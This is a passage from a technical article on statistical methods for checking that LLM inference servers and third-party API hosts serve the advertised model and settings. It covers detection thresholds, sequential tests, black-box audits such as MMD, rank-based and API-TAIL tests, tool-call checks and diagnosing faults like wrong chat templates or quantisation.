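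Hardware differences can trigger a detector even when the server is correct. Karvonen and colleagues saw this when cross-entropy seemed to distinguish one random seed from another, which it should not be able to do. They consider the effect minor compared with the signal from real faults. A researcher can check for it by running a correct server on the same hardware as the faulty one. If the detector flags the correct server too, it is at least partly measuring hardware. In production, the same effect could cause a wave of false alarms when a provider introduces a new chip.

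### How many tokens a check needs

A verifier can estimate the necessary batch size from the average and standard deviation of the token scores. The calculation is simplest for exact match, which scores each token 1 or 0. These are the rates for Qwen3-8B from the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues:

| Server | Match rate | Standard deviation | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.09 | |
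| 4-bit weights | 0.92 | 0.27 | 144 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.97 | 0.17 | 918 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.97 | 0.18 | 990 |

The last column gives the batch size for 1% false positives and 99% detection. The average over n independent tokens has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation for one token. In a normal distribution, 1% of values are more than 2.33 standard errors below the mean. The threshold should therefore be 2.33 standard errors below the correct server's match rate, and the faulty server's match rate should be 2.33 of its own standard errors below the threshold. Both distances have to fit between the two match rates, which gives

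√n = 2.33 × (s₀ + s₁) / (m₀ − m₁),

where m₀ and s₀ are the match rate and standard deviation for the correct server, and m₁ and s₁ are those for the faulty one. For 4-bit weights, √n is 2.33 × 0.36 / 0.07, or about 12, so n is about 144. For the 8-bit KV cache, √n is 2.33 × 0.27 / 0.02, or about 31.5, so n is about 990.

These figures are sensitive to rounding. The true difference behind 0.99 and 0.97 could be from 0.01 to 0.03, and the batch size depends on the square of that difference. The standard deviations help narrow the range, because a score that is always 0 or 1, with mean m, has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). A value of 0.09 implies a match rate of about 0.992, and 0.18 implies about 0.966. At these rates, the 8-bit cache needs only about 620 tokens.

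The normal distribution is also a rough fit when mismatches are rare, and a correct server should produce only one or two in 144 tokens. If the mismatch rates are exactly 1% and 8%, then under the binomial distribution, flagging batches with six or more mismatches gives 0.3% false positives and 98% detection. Lowering the limit to five would raise the false-positive rate to 1.5%, so no limit gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1%.

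Assuming that tokens are independent can cause larger errors. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found an average of 4.61 mismatches per answer when they replayed correct answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B. 25% of the answers had no mismatches, whereas only about 1% would have had none if mismatches were spread evenly at random. Differences in answer length explain some of this gap, but mismatches probably also cluster in certain answers.

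If m tokens come from each answer and the scores of any two tokens in the same answer have a correlation of ρ, the required number of tokens is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 500 tokens per answer and a correlation ρ of only 0.01, this factor is about 6, which raises the token count from 990 to about 5,900. Taking ten tokens from each of many answers would reduce the factor to 1.09, but the verifier would have to process more prompts. The verifier can avoid estimating ρ by calibrating on batches with the same number of whole answers as the batches it will test.

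### When a fault affects only part of the traffic

Anthropic's misrouting bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Suppose a provider of Qwen3-8B accidentally serves 0.8% of its traffic with 4-bit weights, and the verifier averages all the scores. The overall match rate falls by 0.008 × 0.07 = 0.00056. The standard deviation stays close to 0.09, so √n is 2.33 × 0.18 / 0.00056 ≈ 749, and the verifier needs about 560,000 tokens instead of 144. If 16% of traffic were affected, it would need about 2,200.

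A sample of 560,000 tokens would be enough only if the match rate of correct servers stayed constant to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. A slight change in the prompts or the mix of GPUs could shift the rate by more than that, and averaging over more tokens would not remove the shift.

Scoring each server separately takes far fewer tokens. Suppose the provider has 125 equally busy servers, one of which has the fault. If the verifier tested each at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in each round. To keep the chance for the whole round at 1%, it can divide that 1% among the 125 tests (the Bonferroni correction). Each server then needs about 190 tokens by the formula above, or 24,000 in total. The normal approximation underestimates the tokens needed at such a strict threshold, but even twice as many would be less than a tenth of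 560,000.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found a similar effect when monitoring answer quality with another language model as judge. When quality declined mildly on only one topic, a monitor that combined all topics missed the decline at all three sampling rates tested, while a monitor that scored each topic separately detected it at all three.

If the verifier doesn't know in advance which groups to separate, it can score each request and combine only the worst scores. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a method for detecting providers that inflate the number of tokens they bill for, asks 20 questions and adds up the three highest scores, because averaging all 20 would weaken the evidence if the provider inflated only some answers. The verifier has to calculate the threshold for the three highest of 20 scores too, since even a correct server's three worst answers will look worse than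 average.

### Finding faults in rare tokens

Averaging can also hide a fault that affects only a few tokens in each answer. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose uniformly at random from the k most probable tokens, with k set to 2 or 32. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average Token-DiFR margin detected both versions with fairly small batches, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it could not distinguish the k = 2 version from the honest pool.

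They then tried a pooling rule that sets every score below the 99.99th percentile of correct servers' scores to zero and averages the result. With 10,000 tokens, this rule raised the restricted AUC for the same bug to 1.0. Their paper gives two caps for the remaining scores, the 99.99th percentile in the text and the 99.999th in a figure caption, so anyone repeating the test should try both.

The rule probably works mainly by counting filtered tokens. When the leading token has a probability above 95%, the specified top-p filter excludes every other token. If the bug then picks the runner-up, the reference treats it as a filtered token with the maximum score. The bug produced 31 filtered tokens per 10,000, compared with 11 or 12 on the accepted servers that differed from the reference. A count of 12 typically varies by about 3.5 by chance, so 31 is well above the normal range. This is hard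 to see in the average margin because the A100 server had many moderately large margins.

A temperature of 1.1 produced 40 filtered tokens per 10,000 on this model, so the tail-focused rule might also detect that setting. Karvonen and colleagues report the result only for the bug. The rule would be a poor choice for faults that cause many small disagreements and few large ones.

The cap on individual scores involves a similar trade-off. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 99.9th percentile of a correct server's margins was 0.12 and the 99.999th was 4.28. Without a low cap, one harmless token with a margin of 4.28 adds about 0.004 to the average of a 1,000-token batch. An 8-bit KV cache raises the average by only about 0.01, so a few such tokens could look like a fault. Capping scores at 0.12 reduces the effect of each such token to about 0.0001. But the cap also limits the score of a seriously wrong token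 to 0.12, which makes a rare bug harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for quantisation and one at the 99.999th for rare bugs. A well-chosen cap could reduce the tokens needed by a factor of more than five. Running several detectors in parallel can cover both kinds of fault, but each detector adds false alarms. Five detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, could together flag up to 5% of sound batches. Limiting each to 0.2% would keep the total to at most 1%.

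### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 batches a day, of which 10 are faulty, using a test that detects 90% of faulty batches and has a 1% false-positive rate. The test will catch 9 faulty batches and flag about 100 of the 9,990 sound ones, so only about 8% of the alarms will be real.

| | Faulty batches | Sound batches | Share of alarms that are real |
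|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 10 | 9,990 | |
| Flagged once | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Flagged again in an independent retest | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |

If the second result is independent of the first, retesting every flagged batch raises the share of alarms that are real from 8% to 89%. On average, the retest flags 8.1 of the 9 faulty batches and one of the 100 sound ones. But the provider now catches 81% of faulty batches instead of 90%.

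The provider has to retest with new answers from the server that produced the flagged batch. Replaying the same answers on the same reference would give almost the same scores, so nearly every false alarm would be repeated. Even with new answers, a server with an intermittent fault may pass the second test.

Retesting on new tokens is still not enough if the false alarms have a systematic cause. Suppose 50 of the 100 false alarms come from a type of GPU that was missing from the honest pool, and its batches fail the retest 90% of the time. The retest would flag about 45 of those 50, one of the other 50, and the 8.1 faulty batches, so only 15% of its alarms would be real. A second reference that matches the server's hardware would help, because the scores would no longer include the difference between GPUs.

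### Testing continuously

The thresholds so far apply to a single test. An operator who repeats a test with a 1% false-positive rate every day has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking a running average after every new result also makes false alarms more likely. Li reproduced a common monitoring method, which repeats a 5% test on a rolling window each time a result arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of the method's 60 alarms came before the change.

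A sequential test lets the operator check the evidence after every result without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. One kind, called an e-process, works like a series of bets that the server is faulty. The evidence starts at 1. Suppose a warning sign appears in at most 2% of answers from a correct server. The monitor multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(1 − 0.02) if an answer has the sign and by 1 − λ × 0.02 if it doesn't, where λ is the size of the bet.

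With λ = 5, the two factors are 5.9 and 0.9. On a server where the sign appears exactly 2% of the time, the average factor is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the evidence ever reaching 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If a fault makes the sign appear in 20% of answers, the evidence typically grows by about 31% per answer and reaches 200 after about 20 answers.

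Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied this method to replayed answers. Between 41% and 87% of correct answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch, so they could not treat a mismatch alone as a warning sign. Instead, they looked for mismatches at positions where the reference's best token was well ahead of the second-best after the noise was added, because rounding rarely changes the choice there. They averaged the evidence from seven minimum gaps, ranging from zero to about 2.2, so they did not have to guess which would work best. Each answer gives only a yes or no for each gap, so the method does not assume that tokens within an answer are independent.

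The method still requires an estimate of how often correct servers show each sign. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated this from 125 answers per model and used an upper confidence limit to allow for error. The limits have a 0.5% chance of being too low and the test itself has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, which add up to 1% however long monitoring continues. With so few answers, the limits have to be high. Even a sign that never appeared in the 125 answers would have a limit of 5.6%. Reducing this to 1% would take about 720 answers and would let the monitor detect smaller increases.

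In simulations of 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models, the test raised no alarms on streams from correct servers. A rule that raised an alarm at the first highly suspicious token falsely flagged at least 98% of those streams. Each model's streams all came from the same 250 test answers, so the lack of alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate runs would be. The test detected conspicuous tampering after a median of 6 to 14 answers. When the altered tokens were confined to near-ties, it detected almost none of the tampered streams from the two mixture-of-experts models, whose correct servers also had more mismatches at wide gaps.

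The 1% guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts remain the same as during calibration. A shift towards longer answers, for example, could cause false alarms because longer answers contain more positions where a mismatch can occur. The server also has to be working correctly during calibration, or the monitor will treat any fault as normal. A verifier can build tolerance for a known small difference into the test. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) does this with a betting test that compares two models' behaviour and accepts differences up to an explicit limit.

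A long period of normal service can also delay detection. The monitor designed by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues starts betting only when the average rate over all past answers exceeds the calibrated limit. Suppose the limit is 5.6% and 1% of the first 10,000 answers show a sign. If a fault then raises the rate to 50%, the average will take more than 1,000 further answers to pass the limit. Their simulations did not test this, because the tampering was present from the first answer.

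Restarting the test regularly would solve this problem, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. A provider that restarts a 1% test every day should expect at most three or four false alarms a year from each stream it monitors. If it monitors 125 servers separately, it could get more than one false alarm a day, so it would need a stricter limit for each server or less frequent restarts.

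## Auditing an endpoint run by someone else

A customer of an open-weight host usually gets only text. If the host accepts a seed or returns log-probabilities, the customer can use the scores described earlier. Otherwise, the best method depends on whether the host applies temperature 0 when asked and how much the customer knows about the host's other settings.

### Replaying greedy answers

At temperature 0, the auditor doesn't need a seed. The auditor rebuilds each prompt with their own copy of the chat template, then runs the prompt and the host's answer through a local copy of the model. The result is more reliable if the host returns token ids, because retokenising the text can add mismatches.

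In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens from each company. Over that many independent tokens, a match rate of 97.8% would be ten standard errors below 98%, so even tiny differences are statistically significant. An auditor therefore also needs to know how large a difference matters, which they judged by comparing the scores with calibrated reference bands.

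Old chat templates probably explained much of the divergence found at two of the companies. A host with an old template gives the model a slightly different prompt from the one the auditor replays, so the answers diverge from the reference even if the weights are correct. A high divergence score shows that the host followed a different specification from the auditor's, but the answers may be just as good. The auditor would have to test answer quality separately to show that customers lost anything.

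A low score is also limited evidence, because greedy decoding shows only which token ranks first. If the reference gives the leading token a probability of 0.58 and the host's model gives it 0.95, greedy decoding gives the same answer for both, although their sampled answers would differ considerably. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, criticise audits based on greedy decoding for this reason, since users often sample. A dishonest host could also reserve the correct model for temperature-0 requests, so good results on those requests do not establish that the host uses the correct model for the rest of its traffic.

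### Comparing two samples of text

Gao and colleagues test sampled text directly. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the endpoint and several from a reference server, using the same settings. Even if both servers are correct, their answers will differ, but on average two answers to the same prompt should be as similar when they come from different servers as when they come from the same one.

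The test measures this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

Gao and colleagues define the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose the reference answers "the red car" and "the red bus", while the endpoint answers "the blue car" and "a blue car". The two reference answers agree at two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer agree at 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

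To decide whether this value is large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples and recalculate the MMD. In the example, there are only two other ways to divide the four answers into pairs, and both give −1. The real division gives the highest value, but it would do so one time in three by chance. With ten answers in each sample, there are 92,378 possible divisions, so the auditor can get much stronger evidence.

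This similarity measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If a reference answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, an endpoint that answers "New Angeles" and "Los York" equally often has an expected MMD of zero. Faults like this are unlikely, and Gao and colleagues found the simple measure more sensitive in small samples than measures that can distinguish any two distributions. One of those measures counts only identical answers, which are rare when the answers are long and sampled.

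Gao and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4% across quantised and watermarked versions of the models. A watermark is a hidden bias in the choice of tokens that lets a company recognise its own text later. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit models from 32-bit ones, but this hardly matters to an auditor who accepts both. It also detected the change in Llama 3 8B more than half the time after one round of further training on 1,000 examples.

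### What an audit of 31 endpoints found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as correct, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. The most expensive test of one endpoint on one set of prompts cost $0.93.

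The results do not show why these endpoints differed. In one example, Perplexity's continuations of a book reference all gave the publisher and date as St. Martin's Press, 1988, while the full-precision model's answers varied more. A lower temperature or a narrower top-p filter could have this effect without any change to the weights. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this does not mean that Perplexity had swapped the model. Larger distances were moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy on a coding test (R² = 0.39).

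Passing was weak evidence that an endpoint was unmodified. Hosts often return text without tokens, so Gao and colleagues had to compare characters, which lowered the detection rate for quantisation. Even when one model replaced another, the character-based test distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. Together.ai, one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect the output, said that it used quantisation, yet it passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper declares this and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication.)

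### Ranking each answer among the reference's answers

Ten identical requests in a row are easy for a host to recognise. It could send them to the correct model or answer them from a cache. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once and taking the prompts from real conversations. Their method works as follows:

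1. The auditor gets one answer to a prompt from the endpoint and generates 100 answers to it on local weights.
2. It replays each answer and finds every token's rank, which is 1 for the token the reference considers most probable, 2 for the next and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. It calculates the share of the 100 reference answers that score below the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
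4. It repeats this for 100 prompts and tests whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If a four-token answer has ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1, its score is (log 3)/4, or 0.27. If 90 of the reference's 100 answers score lower, the share is 0.9. A correct endpoint should produce a share of 0.9 for some prompts but not for most.

The test in the last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

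where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. With four prompts, the evenly spread values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 are close to these and give ω² = 0.02. Shares of 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.47, because the reference finds all four answers unusual. The threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is about 0.46 in large samples.

A full audit needs 100 requests to the host but 10,000 answers from the reference. Replaying greedy answers needs only one pass of the reference over each served answer.

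Zhu and colleagues used both the rank test and the MMD test to compare commercial hosts with a local A6000 GPU. The tests usually agreed. Both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials, and both flagged Gemma 2 9B at Nebius in fewer than half. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service, which the MMD test flagged in every trial and the rank test in 19%. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position in the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged only 21% of trials.

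A single audit could flag a correct host. With the same models running on a local A100, the rank test gave false positives in 6–9% of trials and the MMD test in 8–14%, although both had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. An auditor therefore needs an honest pool here too, and should retest before accusing anyone.

### Small changes and partial substitution

Zhu and colleagues also tested hosts that answer only some requests with an altered model. They varied this share from 0 to 100%, plotted the detection rate at each share, and calculated the area under the curve. The area would be close to 1 for a test that always detected the altered model, and 0.05 for a test that could not distinguish the models, because it would still flag 5% of audits by chance.

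| Altered model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, even when those versions answered every request. Gao and colleagues had more success with 8-bit models, but they compared tokens and used 250 answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Zhu and colleagues used 100 answers of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5, and their MMD test compared characters. The two studies also used mostly different models, so it is unclear how much a larger sample would help.

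With temperature 0 or a shared seed, Token-DiFR can detect 8-bit quantisation within a few thousand tokens. The rank test failed with up to 3,000 tokens from the endpoint. If the host honours temperature 0, replaying greedy answers is therefore better for looking for small numerical changes, unless the auditor suspects that the host treats those requests differently.

Partial substitution is harder to detect because both statistics square the difference between the two distributions. If a substitute answers a randomly chosen share q of requests, the combined distribution is only q times as far from the reference as the substitute's distribution. The squared distance is therefore q² times as large, so at 10% substitution it is 1% of its value at full substitution. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts their test needs is inversely proportional to the squared distance when that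 distance is small, so catching 10% substitution could take about 100 times as many prompts as catching full substitution. They also cite concurrent work that identifies random substitution, quantisation and special treatment of benchmark questions as ways for hosts to evade audits.

### Allowing for settings the auditor does not know

Honest hosts often apply undocumented temperatures, filters, repetition penalties or default system prompts. The rank test is sensitive to changes in temperature and top-p, which is useful when the host has promised particular settings. If the host has made no such promise, the auditor may mistake an ordinary configuration for a different model.

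*API-TAIL* (October 2026) looks for partial substitution while allowing for such differences. It relies on the fact that a changed setting usually affects all the answers a little, while a substitute model makes some answers very unusual. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, replays each answer once on the advertised model, and calculates

z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

where sₜ is the negative log-probability of the token at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance that the reference expects there at temperature T. An answer as surprising as the model's typical samples scores about 0.

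The three tokens in the earlier scoring example had probabilities of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. The expected score is 0.785 and the variance is 0.26. The unlikely token C scores 3.54, 2.76 above the expected score. In an answer with 30 such positions, a correct server should produce C about once. An answer with four Cs has a z of about 3.2 on average.

The auditor then tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one at which the z scores of all 200 answers add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the effect of an undocumented temperature and part of the effect of other settings. A substitute that writes 10% of the answers moves the fitted temperature only slightly (from 0.498 to 0.567 for one model), so its strangest answers still stand out.

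Finally, the auditor counts the answers with a z above 3. If z were normally distributed, about one answer in 740 would exceed this, but in the 30-position example about one correct answer in 125 does. The auditor therefore has to measure how many such answers to expect, using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each model and type of request, and bases the limit on the configuration that produces the most. In the experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 such answers out of 200.

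The developers tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classified as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They sent each endpoint one or both of two kinds of request: short ones with a fixed temperature of 0.5 and at most 30 tokens, and ordinary ones with the host's default settings and up to 400 tokens. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The developers fixed the pool and limits before scoring any of the hosts' answers, which makes this result more convincing. But they judged honesty from the hosts' documentation and a short test of whether the temperature setting worked, so the 26 could have included a host that was secretly substituting models.

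The table gives the detection rate when a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
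| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. On ordinary requests, the version from the developer's own platform almost always went undetected. Even when it answered 25% of 400 requests, the detection rate was 7%. A host that kept an old model running to save money could therefore usually pass this audit. When the substitute was the same model from another host and answered 10% of requests, doubling the sample to 400 requests raised the detection rate from 69% to 93%.

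When calibrated on the same pool of configurations, the rank test and the MMD test failed to detect 10% substitution by any of the main substitutes on short answers. *API-TAIL* ran this comparison itself and adapted both tests, and its main MMD test used only two answers per prompt. With ten answers per prompt and a narrower pool, the MMD test still detected nothing, even at 25% substitution.

The developers simulated these frauds by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers they had generated locally from the advertised model, choosing at random which requests to substitute. A real host might send only easy questions to the cheaper model, whose answers to them would be less unusual.

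The pool of legitimate configurations also affects which endpoints the audit flags. The developers included repetition penalties in the pool because they knew from earlier work that Qwen's own endpoint uses them. Without the penalties, the audit flagged that endpoint 27% of the time on short requests. A host that openly added its own system prompt was outside the group of 26, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short requests and 99% on ordinary ones. The pool also included some 4-bit models, so the audit is poorly suited to detecting quantisation, and it almost never flagged the three Qwen endpoints that used 4-bit weights.

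The host charged less than $0.16 for an audit, which took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The auditor needs the reference's full set of probabilities at each position. With probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, the detection rate for one substitute fell from 69% to 8% on ordinary requests.

### Checking tool calls

Some models are too large for most customers to run. Gao and colleagues give Llama 3.1 405B as an example. An auditor can still compare the endpoint's answers with those from a trusted service, such as the developer's own. The MMD test also works this way, since it needs only two sets of answers. But the trusted service may have undocumented settings, as Qwen's does, and the auditor would then treat those settings as the standard.

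Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, published its K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025 to compare companies that serve the model. It checks tool calls, in which a model's output triggers other software, for example to run a search. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors' tool-calling statistics were only 61–72% similar to those of the reference implementation.

These statistics are much coarser than a token-by-token comparison. A similarity of 70% does not mean that 30% of the answers were wrong. Totals can also hide errors. If the reference calls a tool on 400 of 1,000 requests, a vendor that calls one on a different 400 has the same total. But tool calls matter directly to customers who build software on the model, and the check can also reveal a fault in the program that converts the model's text into a tool call, which a replay of the tokens would miss.

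*AgentProv* (2026) applies a formal test to tool choice. It presents the model with fixed situations in which several tools are available and records which one the model picks. It uses the MMD with a simpler measure of similarity, which is 1 if two samples come from the same situation and show the same choice, and 0 otherwise. The statistic is then the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. Suppose that in one situation the reference searches the web 70% of the time, uses a calculator 20% of the time and answers directly 10% of the time, while the endpoint's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. The result is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in these frequencies, but not a change that leaves them the same.

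### Choosing a method

The changes listed below are the smallest that each method detected reasonably often in the work described here, so they are not fixed limits. The requests and detection rates come from different models and hosts.

| Method | Access needed | Requests to the host | Smallest detectable change | Main cause of false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy replay | Weights and temperature 0, preferably with token ids | Enough for a few thousand tokens; 2,000 prompts in the audit of five companies | 8-bit quantisation | A different chat template |
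| MMD test | Text from the endpoint and a reference, with the same settings | 200–250, with ten answers per prompt | Quantisation of all traffic, but not for every model | A formatting difference, such as a missing space |
| Rank test | Weights, and text sampled with known settings | 100, with one answer per prompt | 4-bit quantisation of much of the traffic | An undocumented temperature or filter |
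| *API-TAIL* | Weights and text, with settings unknown | 200–400, with one answer per prompt | A different model on 10% of requests, except some close relatives | A setting missing from the pool, such as a system prompt |
| Tool-call checks | Tool calls from the endpoint and a trusted service | Depends on the number of situations and the size of the change | A shift in which tools the model calls | A different system prompt or tool-call parser |

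## Finding the cause once a check has fired

An alarm shows that the server departed from its specification, but the cause may be anything from one missing token in the prompt to a defective chip. Once a retest has confirmed the alarm, the provider can start with the explanations that are cheapest to test:

1. It rebuilds the prompt from the original messages with a trusted chat template and compares the token ids with the logged ones.
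2. It compares the logged sampling settings with the specification, then rescores the answers at a few other temperatures and filters to see whether the disagreement disappears.
3. It rescores the answers with other likely seeds, such as the engine's default, and with the random numbers shifted by one position.
4. It compares the hash of the weights with the specified one and replays the answers on the previous version of the model.
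5. It replays the answers on references with an 8-bit KV cache, 8-bit weights and 4-bit weights.
6. It groups the scores by machine, chip type, batch size and the way the model is split across chips.

The first check doesn't involve running the model. The second and third can reuse the logits from the original replay, so the provider can try hundreds of combinations quickly. For example, if the server used a temperature of 1.1, rescoring at 1.1 should bring the match rate back to normal. The best of hundreds of combinations will look good partly by chance, so the provider should confirm it on new answers. The fourth and fifth checks need a new replay for each version. The last usually needs more answers, because one flagged batch may contain only a few from each machine.

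Template faults are a good place to start because they are common and easy to confirm. In their audit, Karvonen and colleagues found the old templates at Cerebras and DeepInfra by manual inspection. A vLLM bug left out the start token and lowered Gemma 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Comparing token ids should reveal a missing token immediately.

The loaded weights may be wrong even when the hash matches, because the hash usually describes the files on disk. Gu and colleagues list one SGLang bug that loaded the output layer's weights incorrectly and another that failed to load them on the second stage of a two-stage pipeline. Both bugs could have occurred with correct files. To rule out such errors, the provider has to compare the weights in the server's memory with the reference's. The provider also has to check the number format of each component, because in one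 vLLM bug only a gate and its bias had the wrong format.

Splitting the model across chips is another likely cause. Of the 17 bugs that Gu and colleagues reproduced, at least four appeared when the model ran on several chips. A provider can test for this by running the same requests on a single chip, if the model fits. Developers used the same approach of switching settings on and off for over 60% of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied, and for a similar share they wrote a small test that reproduced the bug.

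### Reading several scores together

The replay scores can also suggest where to look for the cause. The table gives results from Karvonen and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B on H200 GPUs, with roughly 400,000 tokens in each row. The specified settings were a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. The last column gives the share of served tokens that the reference's filters would have removed, and the margins exclude those tokens.

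| Server | Match rate | Cross-entropy | 99th-percentile margin | Filtered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.29% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 0.92% |
| Wrong seed | 0.76 | 0.51 | 5.58 | 0.04% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.85% |
| Top-p 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 0.00% |

A wrong seed cuts the match rate to 0.76 but leaves the cross-entropy and the share of filtered tokens almost unchanged. The same pattern would appear if the server used the right seed but its random numbers were one step ahead of the verifier's.

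Three of the other faults have the same match rate, 0.97, so the match rate alone cannot distinguish them. A temperature of 1.1 raises the cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.62, twice the increase from 4-bit weights, but its margins are tiny. A top-p of 0.85 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.37 and produces no filtered tokens, but its margins are large. An 8-bit KV cache makes every score slightly worse.

The margins for 4-bit weights (1.04) and a top-p of 0.85 (1.12) are similar, but the two differ in the share of filtered tokens and in whether the cross-entropy rises or falls.

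Some faults produce metrics too similar to tell apart. Quantising the weights to 8 bits gives a match rate of 0.97, a cross-entropy of 0.52, a margin of 0.24 and 0.25% filtered tokens, which is almost the same as for an 8-bit cache, so the provider has to switch each one off in turn to find the cause. The simulated bug that picked randomly between the two leading tokens 1% of the time has the same match rate, cross-entropy and margin as the reference, and differs only in its share of filtered tokens, which is 0.28%.

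Two faults together can also look like a third. With 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.89, the cross-entropy falls to 0.46, and the reference filters out 0.39% of the tokens. A narrower top-p filter could also explain the low cross-entropy, but on its own it should not cause the reference to filter out those tokens.

A single flagged batch is usually too small for this kind of comparison. Over 1,000 tokens, the standard error of the cross-entropy is about 0.03, as large as the effect of an 8-bit cache, and the cache would produce only about three filtered tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard error falls to about 0.01, and the cache would produce about 29 filtered tokens, compared with about 4 from a correct server.

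The numbers also depend on the model and the prompts, so a provider should build its own version of the table by introducing each fault on a test server and replaying the answers to its usual prompts. The faults should include a wrong chat template, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test in this experiment.

### A bug in the engine: Gemma 3

If none of these checks explains the alarm, the fault may be in the engine's code. Most of Gemma 3's layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, but one layer in six should attend to the whole text. vLLM mistakenly applied the window to all the layers, and according to Gu and colleagues, developers took three months to discover the bug.

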